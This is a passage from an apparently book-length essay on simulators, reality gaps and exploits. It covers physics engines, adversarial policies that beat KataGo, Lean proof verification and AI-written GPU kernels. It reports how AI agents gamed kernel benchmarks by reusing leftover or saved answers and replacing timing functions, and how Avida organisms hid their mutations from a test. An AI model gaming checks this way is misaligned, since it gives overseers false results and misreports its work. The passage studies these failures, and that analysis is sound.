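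Suppose, for example, that a real joint swings once a second and loses energy at a rate of 0.5 per second. The first engine uses the implicit Euler method, which falsely removes energy from the swing. With a time step of 5 milliseconds, this false loss is about $h\omega^2 = 0.2$ per second. Engineers who fit the joint's damping to recordings will therefore settle on about 0.3, because the engine's false loss supplies the rest, and the simulated joint will move correctly. If they copy that value into a second engine with no false loss, the joint will lose energy 40% too slowly.

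Morgenstein and colleagues, several of whom work at the robot maker Apptronik, say that the effort of repeating this fitting leads to "simulator lock-in". A team puts months of work into one simulator, adopts it as the standard for predicting what the robot will do, and no longer has the resources to support others. Lock-in also makes tests across simulators less informative, since a team will usually be comparing a carefully tuned simulator with an untuned one.

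They add that a realistic simulator can make good behaviour harder to find. Reinforcement learning starts by trying random joint positions. A heavy robot needs stiff motor control to hold itself up, and stiff control turns these random commands into very large forces. They estimate that a robot scaled up by a factor $c$ needs stiffness proportional to $c^4$, while its motors' maximum torque grows only as $c^3$, so random exploration pushes a larger robot's motors to their limits sooner.

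For Apptronik's Apollo humanoid, the team therefore first trained a policy in IsaacLab with a simplified robot that had weak motor control and no joint friction, delays or torque limits. While the policy was learning to walk, a second network learned to predict the robot's next pose. The team then trained a new policy in its carefully tuned MuJoCo model to follow the predicted poses and ran that policy on the physical robot without further training. The paper gives no success rate.

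This method transfers the sequence of poses from one simulator to the other, but not the motor commands. The original IsaacLab policy would probably have failed in MuJoCo, so testing it there directly would have wrongly suggested that its way of walking could not work in that simulator.

### Interpreting a pass or a failure

If a behaviour fails in a second simulator, it depends on something that differs between the two. That could be an error in either simulator, or a harmless difference that a little more training would overcome. A failure is weak evidence if the second simulator matches the robot so badly that real strategies pass only 30% of the time and exploits pass 20% of the time. In that case, it lowers the probability that the strategy is real from 0.50 to 0.47.

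The robot's bounding gait could easily fail for this reason. It needs a firm push-off, so it might do badly in MuJoCo if the default contact settings let its feet slide, even if it works well on concrete. Similarly, if engineers had run their second test in the simulator that threw correctly placed cans out of baskets, they might have concluded that the policy had learned a trick that worked only in the first simulator.

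Success in a second simulator rules out explanations that depend on features only the first simulator has. It is weaker evidence when engineers repeatedly use the second simulator to choose which discoveries to keep. If they test ten exploits that each independently have a 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one will pass is 89%. The engineers then need a third simulator, or the robot itself, for an independent check, because the second has become part of the search.

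Neither result says anything about strategies that the search never found, such as the springy hop.

When two simulators disagree, engineers can look for the cause by changing one feature at a time, as Brown did with his particles. They can give both engines the same time step, then the same contact stiffness, and check after each change whether the results converge. They can also let the policy practise briefly in the second engine, in case it needs only new timing. If the engines disagree about how far a loaded foot slips, engineers can put the real foot on the warehouse floor, load it with the robot's weight, push it sideways and measure how far it moves.

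## When is the simulator the world itself?

Chess is a rule-defined domain, meaning that its facts follow from rules that a computer can apply exactly. A program that applies those rules correctly implements chess itself, so there is no reality gap. If two chess programs disagree about whether a player may castle out of check, the answer is in the rulebook, and one of the programs has a bug. When two physics engines disagree, by contrast, engineers have to measure the real robot to find out which is closer. An agent trained in a correct chess program can still fail if people score the game differently or if it meets an unfamiliar opponent.

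### Why a winning line carries over

For a correct chess program, $f_{\text{sim}}$ and $f_{\text{real}}$ give the same next position for every position and move. A policy therefore earns the same score in the program as on a wooden board, as long as it faces the same opponent.

A forced win doesn't even depend on the opponent. Let $v(s)$ be 1 if the agent can force a win from position $s$ and 0 if it cannot. The rules give the value of every finished game, and for other positions

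$$v(s) = \begin{cases} \max_a v(f(s,a)) & \text{if the agent moves next} \\ \min_a v(f(s,a)) & \text{if the opponent moves next} \end{cases}$$

To prove a checkmate in five moves, a program must find one good move at each of the agent's turns and check every legal reply. Once it has done this, nobody needs to test the result on a real board. A search through a million lines is no more likely to end in a false win than a search through ten, because the check makes no errors that a larger search could mistake for wins.

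Most of a strong program's knowledge is less certain. Go has roughly $10^{172}$ possible positions, far too many to check, so programs rely on estimates. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, set the pattern for later systems. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the chance of winning. A tree search uses both to look ahead along promising lines and choose a move. AlphaZero plays games against itself, and training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move towards the search's choices and its estimates towards the actual results. It learned chess this way, without any human games.

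In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero's network and chose positions to illustrate them. Four top grandmasters studied the positions and got better at solving others of the same kind. AlphaZero had only played itself, so their improvement is evidence that the concepts were about chess and that people could use them.

The study comes close to the test proposed earlier for Ace's surprising table tennis shot, which was whether players could learn the shot and win points with it. But it had only four participants, and it measured how well they solved selected positions, not whether they won more games. A better score presumably means closer agreement with AlphaZero, which usually but not always means better chess. Schut and colleagues conclude only that AlphaZero may have knowledge beyond what people already knew.

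### A win that depended on the scoring

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The game ends when both players pass. Human players then agree which stones are dead, meaning they could not avoid capture if play went on, and remove them before counting. Computer programs often use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which skip this step. Every stone still on the board counts as alive, and an empty area that touches both colours belongs to neither player.

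Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by self-play much as AlphaZero did. They froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second agent, the adversary, entirely on games against it. The adversary's tree search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary could therefore learn any strategy that beat KataGo, whether or not that strategy would beat other opponents.

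Their first adversary secured one corner of the board and left scattered stones in the large area that KataGo controlled. KataGo, playing without tree search, passed before capturing these stones. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and under Tromp-Taylor rules KataGo got no points for the area containing the stray stones. The adversary won 99.9% of games this way, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. In a Go club, the players would have removed the stray stones and KataGo would have won easily.

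KataGo had trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules, so passing was a real mistake in the game it was playing. But the adversary had discovered nothing useful for people who count dead stones differently. The same program can simulate one version of Go exactly and another only approximately. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

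### Strength against familiar opponents

The team then trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo, and the adversary found an attack that works in ordinary play. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

This adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. When KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the adversary still won 95.7% of 1,052 games. It won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

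Capturing a ring of stones is legal under any version of the rules, so differences in scoring can't explain these losses. KataGo's opponents in training can. Let $u(\sigma, \pi)$ be the probability that player $\sigma$ beats player $\pi$ when they swap colours between games. Self-play improves $\pi$ against opponents much like itself, whereas its exploitability depends on the best opponent it could possibly meet:

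$$E(\pi) = \max_\sigma u(\sigma, \pi) - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

An agent's exploitability is the highest win rate any opponent could achieve against it, minus 0.5, the share of games a perfect player would win against another perfect player. An adversary won 97.3% of its games against an unpatched KataGo that examined 4,096 positions per move, so that version's exploitability was at least 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5.

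The adversary is nevertheless a poor Go player. Human amateurs beat it, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. KataGo's record was impressive partly because none of its opponents had tried this attack.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won more than 90% of his games. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose.

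Other players have since used the same kind of attack to beat four other Go programs: ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. The original adversary, which had trained only on KataGo, won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Its exact moves seem to have been specific to KataGo, but the general idea exploited a weakness that many Go programs share. Testing KataGo only against other self-trained programs might never have revealed that weakness, just as testing an agent in two physics engines can fail to reveal a faulty floor if both engines have the same fault.

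### What later defences achieved

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, KataGo had become almost immune to the original adversary, which lost all 50 games in one test. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the improved KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

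Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions and tried two more defences of their own. In one of these, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. These are some of the results for newly trained attackers:

| Defended program | Attack | Positions examined per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
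|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network received a list of the moves the rule forbade.

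After nine rounds of defence, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games to attacks it had already faced, and deeper search also lowered the attackers' win rates. But the attacker that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defended program. People see the new ring attacks as small variations on the old ones and find them no harder to stop.

For their other defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The ring attack beat this program as well. They therefore suspect self-play, because an agent whose only opponent plays as it does may rarely explore the positions used in the attack. They ruled out the convolutional network as the explanation but did not compare self-play with another kind of training. They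 also tested no version of KataGo later than May 2024, and later versions may be harder to beat.

### Beyond board games

For any other domain we can ask what fixes the facts, and compare that with what the computer calculates.

| What people want to learn about | What fixes the facts | Where a gap can open |
|---|---|---|
| Chess or Go | The rules | Other opponents or versions of the rules |
| Mathematics, through formal proof | The axioms and rules of logic | Translation into a formal statement |
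| A video game | The game's code | Another version or machine |
| The speed of a program | A physical processor | Differences between the test and real use |
| Driving, through a racing game | Real tyres and roads | The game's physics |
| A robot | Its body and surroundings | The physics engine |
| An economy | What people do | Assumptions about behaviour |

A racing game can fall at two places on this scale, depending on where the result will be used. The fastest line through a simulated corner is a fact about the game. If a team wants to drive that line on a physical track, the game's tyre model is only an approximation, and there is a reality gap. Table tennis has exact rules, but they don't determine how a ball leaves a racket, so Ace's engineers had to measure it.

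Economies are harder to simulate than robots, because the simulated households behave as a modeller specified. An agent that designs taxes for them might find one that raises a lot of money only because the modeller gave the households no way to avoid it. Real people may also change their habits in response to a new tax, so a simulator that matches their past behaviour can still be wrong about how they will respond.

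### From a formal statement to its meaning

Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof runs to 17 million lines. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it after checking that:

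1. The formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, correctly expresses the hypothesis.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly the statement in Mathlib.
4. The proof itself is valid.

Computers could do the last three checks. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. But comparing formal statements can't show whether they express what Bernhard Riemann meant, so experts in Lean and number theory had to read the definition and judge whether it was right. Without their work, the formal statement would still have been proved, but nobody could have been sure that it was the Riemann hypothesis.

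Formal statements do not always match their intended meaning. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, in which contributors have corrected 291 such mismatches. In 83% of these, the formal version misrepresented a clear original. In others, the original was vague or mistaken. For example, an AI system called Aristotle proved one reading of a problem by Paul Erdős in January 2026. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), the published wording was so vague that nobody could tell whether Erdős intended this version. Aristotle proved a clarified version two days later.

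The maintainers of the collection regularly run automated provers on it to look for proofs and disproofs, and when they inspect the results they mostly find errors in the statements. An easy proof of a famous conjecture is a warning sign, like Feldt's near-perfect aircraft controllers. It can expose a bad formalisation, just as an exploit exposes a bug in a physics engine.

Proof checkers can also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports one that made Lean display a short, false proof of the theorem as correct. Lean's developers fixed the bug because people use Lean to learn about mathematics, not about Lean itself. The false proof was an exploit, like the warehouse robot's stamp.

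To guard against such bugs, the Lean and Mathlib communities ran the Riemann proof through checkers written by different people in different programming languages. Two of these checkers have proofs, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false result. Using several programs helps much more here than it does with physics engines that share the same approximations, because each checker is supposed to apply the rules of logic exactly, so only a bug could make it accept a false proof.

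### A bug that belongs to the game

In the arcade game Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and changes their colours. *Back to Basics* (2018) tested evolution strategies on the Atari version. These methods repeatedly make random changes to a network's weights and move the weights towards the changes that score well. One agent finished the first level and then kept hopping about, seemingly at random. The cubes began to blink and the score shot up, but the game did not go on to the next level.

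The agent had found a bug in the game itself. When the researchers ran the same network 30 times from different starting conditions, it got a low score in 22 of those runs. The agent was therefore unreliable at triggering the bug, but its low scores are not evidence that the bug wasn't real.

The designers of Q*bert presumably never intended the bug, but it is part of the game because the code determines what happens. By the definition used for robots, the trick is not an exploit, because the target system has the same bug. Box surfing is likewise a real strategy in simulated hide-and-seek, though not in a room with real boxes. If the researchers wanted an agent that played Q*bert skilfully, the points were a misspecified reward.

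The agent played in an emulator, a program that imitates the original console. If the target is a record score on a real 1980s console, the emulator is a simulator, and only a trial on the console can show whether the trick works there.

### Fast programs that skipped the work

A program's speed is a physical fact because it depends on a real processor. In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI released the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that uses language models to write faster kernels. A kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics processor, for example to multiply two large tables of numbers. Sakana tested its kernels with KernelBench, a benchmark that compares each kernel's output with that of a trusted reference program and then compares their running times.

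*Kevin* (2025) explains a flaw in this test. The harness, the software that runs the test, ran the reference program first. The new kernel then received the same piece of memory for its own output, with the correct answer still in it. A kernel that calculated only part of the answer, and left the rest of the memory alone, would pass. If running time is proportional to the work done, a kernel that calculates a fraction $q$ of the answer appears to be

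$$\text{speedup} = \frac{1}{q}$$

times as fast, so one that calculates 1% of it appears 100 times as fast. The remedy was to run the new kernel before the reference.

*EvoEngineer* (2025) tested the kernels that Sakana had released and found a median speedup of 0.82, compared with the original figure of 1.13, so a typical kernel was slower than the reference program. The number of tasks with any improvement fell from 63 to 22. But when *EvoEngineer* reran Sakana's method with the flaw fixed, the method found faster kernels for 49 tasks. The search could find real improvements, but the faulty test had led it to keep false ones instead.

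Sakana's researchers published a stricter benchmark later that year in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which acknowledges that existing tests had exploitable loopholes and too little variety. *Kernel Contracts* (2026), citing their work, reports that cheating kernels achieved false speedups of 50 to 120 times, some by storing the answers to particular test inputs. The overall speedup on 200 tasks dropped from 3.13 times to 1.49 times.

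The processor did finish the cheating kernels sooner, so nothing was wrong with the physics. The kernels were exploits because they relied on a leftover answer that existed only in the test, and they would have given wrong results in a real program.

Better tests have not ended the problem. In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), some kernels appeared more than 1,000 times faster because they returned saved answers from an earlier run. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) rejected 589 kernels, 14.5% of those that AI agents submitted. In 134 cases the agents had replaced the functions that measure time, and in 67 they had reused saved answers. The stories about simulated creatures did not include a count like this. The count is still uncertain, because the detectors may have missed some exploits and rejected some legitimate kernels.

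### When people disagree about the domain

*SOL-ExecBench* counts it as cheating when a kernel calculates at lower precision than the task called for and converts the result afterwards. This was the most common offence, with 259 cases. But engineers often reduce precision when the extra digits don't matter, and in such a program the same kernel would be a real improvement. Whether it is an improvement depends on how much accuracy the users need, which can't be determined by running the kernel on the processor.

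Mathematicians had a similar disagreement in September 2026, over the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids:

$$\partial_t u + (u \cdot \nabla)u - \nu \Delta u + \nabla p = f, \qquad \nabla \cdot u = 0$$

Here $u$ is the fluid's velocity, $p$ its pressure, $\nu$ its viscosity and $f$ an external force, such as gravity. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can blow up, meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The official problem description, by Charles Fefferman, lists four statements, and a proof of any one is enough. In statements A and B, flows without an external force stay smooth. In C and D, a flow can break down, and a smooth external force is allowed.

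OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. About 10,000 AI agents had found the proof together, and another model had then formalised it in Lean. The proof describes a fluid that starts at rest and forms a shrinking vortex that spins ever faster, while the fluid's total energy stays finite. The Lean statement came from the *Formal Conjectures* collection with only technical changes, so OpenAI had not tailored it to the proof.

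The external force is what remains when the chosen flow is put into the left-hand side of the equations. Any flow solves the equations if we can choose the force this way. The difficulty was keeping the force smooth while the speed grew without limit, which requires enormous terms to cancel almost exactly.

Many experts had wanted a blowup without an external force. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett quotes the mathematician Luis Silvestre as saying, "The most important problem is unsolved," though Silvestre agrees that the proof settles the Clay problem. Diego Córdoba, who developed the underlying approach with Luis Martínez-Zoroa, defends including a force because every known fluid is subject to one. Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* that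 he was thrilled it was solved.

OpenAI says that it assigned A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, so people had chosen the version with a force before the search began. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had also been working on that version for years. Both facts count against Howlett's description of the result as a loophole that a language model found and exploited.

In *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations with analytic forcing* (2026), Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol consider flows that, like OpenAI's, have a core that is perfectly symmetric about an axis and obey certain limits on how fast the speeds grow. They prove that such a flow cannot blow up if the force is zero, or analytic (a stricter condition than smoothness), near the point where the speed would become infinite. OpenAI's construction therefore cannot work without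 a force, but a flow without those two features might still blow up with no force.

Everyone in this dispute can accept the whole proof. It settles the question Fefferman wrote down, but not the one Silvestre considers more important. For an engineer studying water, the equations themselves are a model. They treat a fluid as continuous at every scale, but water consists of molecules, which can't move infinitely fast.

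## Can a simulation teach us anything new about the world?

Strictly speaking, an engineer who simulates water with the Navier–Stokes equations learns only what follows from those equations. Robot simulators likewise compute the consequences of equations, measurements and settings that people supplied, so it is puzzling how running one could teach anyone something new about a robot. Philosophers of science have debated this puzzle mostly using weather forecasts, economic models and evolving bacteria, but we can test their arguments on two behaviours of trained agents. The racing drone Swift learned in simulation to make a tighter turn than human champions, and the turn worked on a real track. Some early policies for the Open Ant robot learned to move it forward in the MuJoCo simulator by jittering its feet, but the physical robot could not reproduce the movement.

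### Working through an argument

Beisbart (2012) argues in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?* that running a simulation amounts to working through an argument. The premises give the starting state and the rule for each step, and the conclusion gives the later states. His example is a piece of gum that hangs from a ceiling on a thread while someone pushes it back and forth. A program can compute the swing with Euler's method, a simple stepping method that Sims's simulator also used. One rule updates the thread's angle and another updates its speed.

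Anyone who accepts the starting values and these two rules has to accept the resulting numbers, at least approximately, since the computer rounds them. A patient person could do the same calculation on paper.

The conclusion can still be new to someone who already accepted the premises, because nobody has worked out everything that follows from what they know. Wendy Parker (2020), in *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation*, gives the example of a man who knows his height (1.8 metres), his weight (75.5 kilograms) and how to calculate body mass index. Until he does the calculation, he may not know that his index is about 23.3.

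For Beisbart, the result of a simulation is a conditional statement: if the premises are true, so is the conclusion. In Swift's case, if a drone moves as the simulator computes, the tight turn saves time. In the Ant's case, if feet, floor and motors behave as they do in the MuJoCo model, jittering moves the robot forward. Both statements are true, and the engineers learned both by running a program. But the Ant's premise was false, and only Swift's simulator matched its machine closely enough for the conclusion to hold outside the computer.

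The falsehood can be hard to see in the premises. If nobody pushes Beisbart's gum, friction should bring it to rest. Euler's method can instead make it swing wider and wider, just as it sped up Sims's twitching swimmers, even though every step of the calculation follows from the rules.

Beisbart accepts that scientists don't believe such rules are literally true. They need further reasons to think the rules follow the real system closely enough. Finding those reasons is called validation, and he leaves it out of his account of a single run. His account therefore explains how we learn what a simulator implies, but not the difference between Swift's turn and the Ant's jitter, which is entirely a matter of validation.

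### Can a simulation confound us?

Morgan (2005), in *Experiments versus models*, accepts that a model can surprise the person who built it. But the builder set the limits on what the model can do, so we can always, at least in principle, trace a surprising result back to something in the model. An experiment can confound us as well as surprise us, by producing a result that existing theory cannot explain.

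One of Morgan's examples is a classroom market that the economist Edward Chamberlin ran in the 1940s. He gave students cards that limited the prices at which they could buy or sell, then let them bargain. The average price was lower than standard theory predicted, and the number of sales was higher. Chamberlin began to doubt that markets even tend towards the predicted equilibrium. The students could confound him only because they were free to trade at prices other than the predicted one. Morgan warns that an experiment loses this power to confound if its rules force people to behave according to a model.

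The Ant's jitter fits Mary Morgan's account of surprise. Lupu and colleagues looked for the cause in the simulated contacts and motors, and changing those settings removed the jitter. Thompson's evolved tone detector comes closer to confounding, because the circuit needed cells that, according to the chip designers' model, should have had no effect.

Emily Parke (2014), in *Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege*, denies that experiments in general have an advantage here. She points out that researchers often do not know everything about their own models. They may not have written the code, or may have written it in a language that hides how the computer carries it out. Even if they knew all the rules, they would still need to run the program to learn what the rules produce.

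One of her examples comes from Avida, a program in which self-copying pieces of code compete for computer memory. Its researchers wanted a population that could not adapt. They ran each new mutant in a separate test environment and killed any that had gained a beneficial mutation, but the population kept adapting. The organisms had evolved to perform worse when they received the test's inputs, so their beneficial mutations went undetected and they survived.

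Parke distinguishes unexpected behaviour like this from hidden mechanisms, which are present from the start without anyone knowing. Barbara McClintock found one while studying the colour patterns of maize, when she discovered that genes can move along a chromosome. Parke thinks simulations can also contain a kind of hidden mechanism. In a model called Sugarscape, simulated agents that simply move to the nearest rich patch of sugar produce migrations and an unequal distribution of wealth, and it is surprising that such simple rules are enough. She concedes that physical systems are probably much better places to find unknown mechanisms at the level of molecules or individuals.

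Physics engines also contain mechanisms that their users don't know about. The faulty threshold in PhysX that threw cans out of baskets could puzzle a robotics researcher as much as an unexplained laboratory result. But the explanation Zhou and colleagues found was about the software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) describes a defence of Morgan by the philosopher Adrian Currie, who argues that the kind of surprise she had in mind comes from bringing theory into contact with the world. For the Open Ant, that contact came when the physical robot failed to do what the simulated one did.

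### What is the experiment on?

Some philosophers argue that simulations are experiments. According to the encyclopedia, Stephen Norton and Frederick Suppe held that this is why simulations can justify beliefs about the world, provided that certain formal relations hold between the computer, the model and the real system. The encyclopedia's objection is that hardly any real simulation meets these conditions. In *Does matter really matter?*, Parker (2009) makes the more modest claim that simulation studies are, in a straightforward sense, material experiments on a programmed computer.

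Her description fits the study of exploits very well. When engineers replay the jitter with different contact settings, they intervene on MuJoCo and observe how it responds. If MuJoCo is also what they want to understand, they need no further argument to connect the experiment to its subject. Herbert Simon suggested in 1969 that people could run a simulation to investigate the simulation itself. Swift's engineers also experimented on a computer, but they wanted to learn about a drone.

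Running a simulation on a physical machine does not close that gap. Barberousse, Franceschelli and Imbert argue in *Computer simulations as experiments* that a simulation's power to represent or predict has to be explained by what the computer's states mean, not by the physical computer. The number that stands for a propeller's speed is informative because of its place in a model of the drone, regardless of which chip stores it. Giere (2009) adds in *Is computer simulation changing the face of experimentation?* that a traditional experiment changes our confidence in a model because it involves a causal interaction with the target. During a test flight, Swift's propellers push on real air, which can push back in ways the model left out.

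Morgan thinks experiments also support stronger conclusions because the laboratory and the outside world contain the same kind of material. Chamberlin's classroom contained real people making decisions, whereas a mathematical model of a market contains only mathematics. Parker replies that the two need to be similar in the ways relevant to the question. Sharing a material may make them similar in those ways, but doesn't guarantee it.

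Parke supports this with an experiment that used the same bacteria to answer two questions. In 1988 Richard Lenski's group founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single cell and let them evolve in identical flasks. After 10,000 generations, three of the populations had mutation rates about a hundred times higher than at the start. The researchers traced this to genes that raise the mutation rate and had spread because they were linked to beneficial mutations. They inferred that the same thing might happen in wild *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. Unlike the first conclusion, this one depends on wild bacteria resembling those in the flasks.

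They also noticed that in one population the average cell size stayed level for 300 generations, rose by more than 25% over the next 100, then levelled off again. They suggested that rare beneficial mutations caused the jump, and that similar mutations might explain sudden changes in the fossil record. This explanation of the fossil record depends on whether beneficial mutations were also rare in the ancient populations and whether their environments were also stable, and it hardly matters that the laboratory organisms were bacteria.

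Robots provide similar cases. Thompson's best circuit did worse in another corner of the same chip, though the material was the same. Swift's simulator shared no material with a drone, but it got the relation between motor commands and movement nearly right, and the turn depended on that relation. For some questions, a calculation may be enough. Parke gives the example of chemists who want to know how the angle between bonds in a familiar molecule will change when one atom replaces another. They can compute the answer, and would be no better placed to answer if they made the molecule.

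In *A tale of two methods*, Winsberg (2009) locates the difference between experiments and simulations in the background knowledge that researchers use to argue that their results hold elsewhere. He too rejects the idea that material similarity separates the two. Suppose a team wants to know whether a new drone can make Swift's turn. If they have test flights of another drone of the same model, they can argue that the factory builds its drones alike. If they have only a simulator, they have to argue that its equations describe propellers, motors and air resistance accurately. Either argument can fail. The first failed for the Atari-playing policies that did worse on a second robot of the same design.

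### Where the knowledge comes from

Parker (2020) explains how a simulation can provide new knowledge without new observations. She compares the simulation to a pathologist who tells a patient that a tumour is benign. The patient has not seen the medical evidence and could not interpret it, but now has good reason to believe it exists. Parker calls this higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about other evidence.

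Her main example is Sam, an imaginary meteorologist who consults a reliable forecasting system and learns that his city will reach about 41°C in two days. The system used recent weather observations that Sam has not seen and specialist knowledge of clouds and rain that he lacks. Nothing he knew before would have justified the prediction, so the knowledge is new to him. She contrasts him with Sarah, an astrophysicist who builds her own simulation from Newton's laws to see whether an undiscovered planet could explain the orbits of icy bodies beyond Neptune. Sarah may be just as surprised by the answer, but it already followed from what she knew.

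Most engineers who train robots are probably more like Sam. They didn't write the physics engine or measure the drag on a propeller, and the simulator gives them access to the work of people who did. Swift's team also resembled Sarah in that they had recorded their own drone's flights and used them to correct the simulator. The simulation computed what all this evidence implied for each turn the policy tried.

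Sam and Sarah both use systems that are highly reliable for their questions, which Parker says is not typical in science. She counts a system as reliable in a given domain if most of the results it would produce there are accurate enough. This standard suits weather forecasting, because forecasters don't run thousands of forecasts for the same day and publish the one with the highest temperature. But a simulator that meets the standard can still be a poor guide to the gait that a training search selects, because the search keeps the highest-scoring gait, which may be one of the few that the simulator badly overrates.

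The same problem arises with one of her definitions of evidence, which says that a result is a good indication of a hypothesis if we would expect to see it when the hypothesis is true but not when it is false. We would expect a very high simulated score from an excellent gait, but also from an exploit. Engineers need a test whose result would differ between the two cases, such as a simulation with a corrected contact model or a physical trial.

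Swift's team found the turn by searching in simulation, but the physical flights provided most of the justification for believing that it works. After hundreds of laps, the team knew that it worked on that track with that drone, and they would have known this even if the policy had come from a lucky guess. Philosophers draw the same distinction between how someone comes across a claim and what justifies believing it.

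The evidence behind the equations matters most for conditions that nobody has tried. If the team wanted to know whether the turn would still work with a slightly heavier battery, they could not find out from the recorded laps alone. They would have to rely on the physics of how extra mass affects a turn, and the laps would give them some reason to trust the simulator's prediction. The equations for an antenna are so well established that a simulation can justify considerable confidence before anyone builds it, but a simulated gait that depends on how a foot slips deserves much less.

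The Ant's jitter doesn't work outside the simulation, so neither the simulation nor the evidence behind it could have justified believing that it would. The physical trial still taught the engineers something about the real world, because it revealed that their model of feet, floor and motors fails when commands change quickly. Giere describes the result of an experiment as greater or less confidence in the fit between a model and its target, and this trial lowered that confidence. The engineers knew where to test the fit because the search had found the jitter.

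### Is an exploit a creative discovery?

Psychologists commonly define a creative product as one that is both original and effective. The Ant's jitter worked in MuJoCo but not on the physical robot, so whether it counts as creative depends on where we judge its effectiveness.

The jitter is a true discovery about an artefact, which is a reason to call it creative. Someone who finds an unknown flaw in a lock has also discovered something real about the lock, and we might call the method ingenious even if the lockmaker objects. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* similarly argues that evolution shows creativity when it produces results that subvert researchers' intentions and expose bugs in their code, and that such results deserve study in their own right.

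The case against it is that the engineers wanted a walking robot. The simulated score mattered to them only as an estimate of how well the real robot would walk, and the jitter raised that estimate without improving the walking. The jitter also may not be original, since other researchers have reported a robot whose feet slid under MuJoCo's default contact settings.

Both views have awkward consequences. If success in the simulator is enough for a strategy to count as creative, a laboratory could make its agents look more creative by switching to a buggier physics engine. Counting only success on the target means that a strategy can become creative later without changing. For example, box surfing would become creative if someone built hide-and-seek robots with propellers, even though the search that found it had no information about such robots.

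The Avida organisms raise a further difficulty. They exist only in their program, so there is no physical system in which their response to the test could fail. The response kept them alive but defeated the purpose of the researchers who designed the test, so we have to choose whose purpose counts as well as where to judge success.

How we define effectiveness changes which results we count, though not what happened in any of these cases. Many of the speedups that Sakana's faulty test found for its AI-written kernels disappeared when other researchers retested them. Someone who wants faster programs should count only the speedups that survived. Someone looking for faults in the test could learn more from the ones that disappeared, as Feldt did from the aircraft controllers that exposed his overflow bug. If the claim is that an agent has found a new way for robots to walk, effectiveness has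 to mean that real robots can walk that way.
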